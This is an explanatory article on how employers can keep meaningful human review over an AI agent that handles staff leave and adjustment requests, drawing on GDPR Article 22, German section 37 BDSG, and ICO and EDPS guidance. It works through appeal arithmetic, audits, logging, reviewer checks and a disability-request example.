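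German tax offices use a rule that employers could copy for other requests. *Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall und Profiling* (2019), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the offices may assess a tax return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing in a field reserved for the purpose. An employer could likewise put the question "Is there anything our records don't show?" on its HR form, and send the request to a person if the worker fills in the box and the agent can't approve it. The sales engineer could mention his manager's permission there. The call-centre worker probably wouldn't think of the team calendar until someone told her it showed three colleagues away, so her employer would still need to ask her before refusing.

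### An agent that can approve but not refuse

The simplest way to divide the work is to let the agent approve requests and leave every refusal to a person. Most workers then get an answer within seconds. If the person's review is meaningful, the refusals fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

German law already treats approvals differently from refusals in insurance. Under section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which DATUREX's *§ 37 BDSG Automated individual decision-making including profiling* reproduces in English, software alone may decide on a benefit under an insurance contract if it grants the customer's request. It may also apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, but if the customer then gets less than they asked for, the insurer must offer human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision. The insurer must tell the customer about these rights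 by the time it announces the result, as Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* notes.

Employers can't rely on section 37, because it covers only insurance. It does show that a legislature saw less need for protection when people get what they asked for. It is unsettled whether the GDPR also treats granted requests differently from refused ones. GDV, the German insurers' association, pointed out in 2023 that Article 22 might not cover granted requests, since it concerns serious effects. But the article might also cover any decision that could have gone against the person, and the German authorities had not ruled that out. In Britain, the ICO lists "approving or refusing" a public benefit among decisions with legal effect. The uncertainty matters for an agent that uses health data to approve disability requests, though hardly for one that approves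 a day's leave.

A partial approval should count as a refusal. GDV gives the example of a customer who claims a daily hospital allowance for 11 days but submits a certificate for only 10. Under section 37, software can't pay the 10 days on its own, because that wouldn't grant the whole request. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays the sales engineer €150 of his €190 has refused him €40, and a person should decide about that €40.

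Under the approve-only design, an approval can still harm a colleague. If two people want the same Friday off and the team can spare only one, the agent approves whoever asked first, perhaps by ten seconds. The other request goes to a manager, who can do little but refuse it, even if it is for a funeral. To avoid this, the employer could have a person allocate the last free place on each day, or collect requests for popular dates until a deadline.

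Refusals also take longer. A manager who dislikes saying no can leave a request unanswered until the date has passed, and the worker then has no refusal to appeal.

Managers may also start refusing requests by habit, because they see only those the agent would not approve, and most of those may well deserve refusal. An employer can help prevent this by presenting the requests as undecided, without the agent's recommendation, and mixing in some that the agent would have approved.

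An agent that is not allowed to refuse requests can still lead workers to give up by asking for one document after another. The employer should count the requests that workers abandon after a message from the agent, and have someone ask a few of those workers why.

### A year of 40,000 requests

How many refusals a person should review in advance depends partly on how many errors appeals would catch. Suppose a company's workers make 40,000 requests a year and it refuses 15% of them, or 6,000. If 8% of those refusals are wrong, the company should have granted 480 more requests that year.

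If the company reviews refusals only on request, the share of errors it corrects is

> appeal rate × success rate,

where both rates refer to workers who received a wrong refusal. If 10% of them appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the company corrects 6% of its errors, or about 29. The other 451 stand.

Suppose instead that a person spends six minutes on every refusal before it takes effect and catches 60% of the errors. This corrects 288 errors and takes 600 hours, or about two hours per correction. The result is the same as if every wrongly refused worker had appealed, as the last row of the table shows.

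| Share of wrongly refused workers who appeal | Errors corrected, if 60% of appeals succeed | Share of all 480 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6% |
| 25% | 72 | 15% |
| 50% | 144 | 30% |
| 100% | 288 | 60% |

If the company had perfect appeal reviewers but still heard from only 10% of these workers, it would correct 48 errors. If it kept its imperfect reviewers but raised the appeal rate to 25%, it would correct 72. The company would therefore gain more from a simple reply button and managers who don't resent its use than from better reviewers.

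The comparison probably makes prior review look too good relative to appeals, because workers who appeal can supply facts missing from the file. If half of the 480 errors came from such facts and the prior reviewer never asked anyone about them, a reviewer who caught 60% of the other errors would correct only 144.

Neither method shows how many refusals are wrong, but a random audit can provide an estimate. With appeals alone, the company sees 29 reversals among 6,000 refusals, or about 0.5%, and may overestimate the agent's accuracy. If an auditor picks 300 refusals at random and checks each against the facts, phoning the worker where necessary, the auditor should find about 24 errors. Allowing for chance, the company could then estimate that between 5% and 11% of its refusals are wrong, or between 300 and 660 a year.

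At 20 minutes a case, the audit takes 100 hours and directly corrects fewer errors than the appeals do. It is mainly useful for showing what causes the errors. If eight of the 24 errors came from outdated team calendars, keeping those calendars current might prevent about 160 wrong refusals the following year.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends audits of this kind. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and calls for samples that include both positive and negative outcomes. Including approvals would let the company find workers who lost out because a colleague wrongly got the last free place. But the EDPS warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling usually finds harm only after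 it has happened and does nothing for people outside the sample. An audit therefore can't replace appeals. The ICO also says in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), that spot checks don't satisfy the British right to human intervention, because the worker has to be able to start the review.

### What a worker should have to show

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued for an individual right modelled on due process. They distinguish precise rules set in advance from broader standards interpreted later, and procedural rights from rights to a particular result. An employer can combine these, for instance by fixing a deadline and naming a reviewer but using a looser standard for when a reason justifies an exception.

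*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes that a worker's evidence should trigger a review if it shows a serious possibility of error. The call-centre worker would meet this test by writing that one of the three colleagues had cancelled her leave. She wouldn't have to prove it, since the team leader can check in a minute. The test is sensible for minor refusals, but an employer shouldn't use it to reject appeals against significant automated refusals, because the GDPR and its British version let people demand human intervention without offering any evidence first.

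*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes, much as Stewart does, that explanations alone are of limited help to someone contesting a decision. Stewart also lists five ways contestation fails, and an employer can test its procedure against them. People may get no reasons, get reasons without evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, find a reviewer who has no clear standards, or win and get nothing. A company that sends workers a detailed explanation with evidence but never reads their replies has solved only the first two problems.

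### Who reviews, and what they see first

A team leader is often the best person to review a refusal before it takes effect, because they know who will actually be at work that day. But they also have to find cover, so someone else should hear the appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends an internal appeal unit that is structurally separate from the people who made the decision, with an outside body to turn to afterwards. A firm with 80 employees can't set up a unit, but it can ask a manager from another department to hear appeals.

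The reviewers also need enough time. Spread over 220 working days, 6,000 refusals come to about 27 a day, or two and three-quarter hours of work at six minutes each. But leave requests cluster around school holidays, so the company needs extra reviewers in those weeks. The EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during reviews.

The reviewer should first see the worker's own words and the current records, then enter a provisional answer, and only then see the agent's recommendation. The EDPS's 2025 paper cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some with recommendations from software. They chose less accurately when the software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An agent's neat paragraph about staffing levels could have the same effect on a manager. The reviewer also needs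 buttons for asking the worker a question and for setting the case aside.

### Why a second model is not human review

EU and British data protection law entitle people to human intervention, so having a second AI model check the first one's refusals isn't enough, even though it would take seconds and cost very little. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms automate their first decision to remove content but requires qualified staff to handle complaints (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

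In practice, a second model that reads the same calendar will also count three colleagues away, and its agreement will look like independent confirmation.

A second model can still help sort cases. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes software that checks whether signs of a protected characteristic lowered a job applicant's score, and sends suspicious rejections to a person before they become final. An HR version could compare the payroll clerk's request with the same request made for childcare. But if only flagged refusals reach a person, the other refusals remain automated decisions, and the employer needs a legal basis for any that have significant effects.

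### What to log

A reviewer should be able to reconstruct a refusal months later, after the calendar and the policy have changed. Besides the rule, the tool calls and the version of the model, the log should therefore contain:

- the worker's exact message and the dates or amounts the agent extracted from it
- a copy of the records as they stood at that moment
- the employer's instructions to the agent, including any private notes on the policy
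- the systems the agent could not search, such as occupational health
- the message the agent sent to the worker.

The log should also cover the human review. The ICO wants organisations to record how the person reviewed the decision, and in *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, it asks for the reasons whenever a reviewer overrules the AI. Recording when the reviewer opened the case and each document will help with later checks.

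Stewart proposes keeping such logs for three years. That is reasonable for refusals, since a worker may bring a claim long afterwards, but an employer will struggle to justify keeping a full record of every approved day off for that long. It can delete the details of approvals after drawing the audit sample, and mask medical information that a reviewer doesn't need.

The employer can test the log by giving ten old refusals to someone who wasn't involved in them. If that person can't work out which fact would have changed each result, the log is incomplete.

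### Deadlines, remedies and repairs

The ICO's draft keeps the usual limit of one month for answering a challenge, which is too long for most leave requests. An employer could promise an answer by the next working day if the leave starts within two weeks, and within three working days otherwise. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the system could pass the case to a more senior manager or, where the team has people to spare, approve the request.

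If the worker was right, the reviewer should be able to grant the request immediately, or arrange other days or compensation if the date has passed. The colleague's cancelled leave may also have caused other workers' requests to be refused, so the employer should rerun any refusals based on the same faulty record.

It then has to prevent the same mistake, and the right repair depends on the cause.

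| Why the refusal was wrong | What to change |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | The form or the model |
| The agent used an old policy | The way the agent gets its copy |
| A record was out of date | The way people update that record |
| The agent lacked a fact | The questions it asks before a refusal |
| The case deserved an exception | The policy, or the list of cases that go to a person |

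Each corrected case should also become a test that any new version of the agent has to pass. The EDPS checklist recommends using feedback from affected people to retrain or update the system, but the ICO's toolkit warns that reviewers can introduce errors. If one team leader refuses every request for a Friday off and the supplier trains the agent on those decisions, the agent may start refusing Fridays off for every team. Someone should therefore check the corrections before they are used to update the agent. Reviewers also need the power to stop the agent when they suspect a general fault, and they should not be punished if they are wrong.

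Workers can detect some faults only by comparing cases. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, distinguishes individual challenges from collective ones, in which people turn personal problems into general issues. An employer can make collective challenges possible by regularly giving the works council or union figures on refusals and reversals for each team, provided the teams are large enough that the figures don't identify individuals.

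### How to tell whether reviewers are reviewing

The easiest thing for an employer to measure is the time a reviewer spends on each case. A review that takes a few seconds is most suspicious when the worker wrote a long explanation. Speed targets encourage such quick decisions. The EDPS describes how staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review, partly because management rewarded volume.

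Reversal rates are harder to interpret. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. A rate that high doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. In the company with 6,000 refusals, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and makes no new ones overturns 288 refusals, and so agrees with the agent about 95% of the time. A reviewer who overturned 5% of refusals at random would have almost the same reversal rate but correct only about 24 errors.

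An employer can tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, and the EDPS suggests adapting the idea to automated decisions. An employer could add invented requests to the queue, such as one the agent recorded for the wrong week, or one where a document in the file contradicts the stated reason. It should also include some correct refusals, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything.

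If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the employer should collect results over several months before judging anyone. The tests must not affect real workers' requests. The employer should tell staff that it runs such tests, but not which cases are false. If a reviewer does poorly, the employer should first check their workload and training.

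### The clerk's request under this procedure

The payroll clerk's request needs a stricter procedure. Because it involves health data and it is uncertain whether Article 22 covers approvals, the safest course is to have a person make the decision, whether the request is approved or refused. This needn't take much staff time. If 200 of the company's 40,000 requests concerned disability, spending an hour on each would take 200 hours a year.

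Suppose she asks on Monday to start at ten because of her stiff joints. The agent recognises a possible disability request, sends it to a named HR officer and tells her the officer's name. It doesn't ask for her medical history. The officer lets her start at ten from Tuesday while the request is pending, so that the wait doesn't leave her in pain.

The officer then asks occupational health whether it has a report that supports a later start. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which concerns government systems, recommends that the criteria built into software never replace those in the law, and the employer should follow that recommendation here. The legal test is whether the later start is a reasonable adjustment, and a report in the personnel file is only one way to help show that. If occupational health had no report, the officer would ask the clerk for other evidence before considering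 a refusal.

Perhaps payroll has to go out at nine on the last working day of each month. The officer should discuss this with her and look for a solution, such as a ten o'clock start on all other days or a colleague who can cover that morning. If the officer still wants to refuse, a second person should assess the request without knowing the officer's view. The EDPS recommends this kind of independent double check for decisions that greatly affect people. If the request is refused, she should get written reasons and be able to appeal to someone outside the payroll department.

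If the agent has already refused her request, the officer should reverse the refusal, remove any late marks she received while waiting, and record that the missing report was in a system the agent couldn't search. The employer should then stop the agent from treating a missing medical report as a reason to refuse, search the log for other refusals with the reason "no report found", and reopen them without waiting for those workers to complain.
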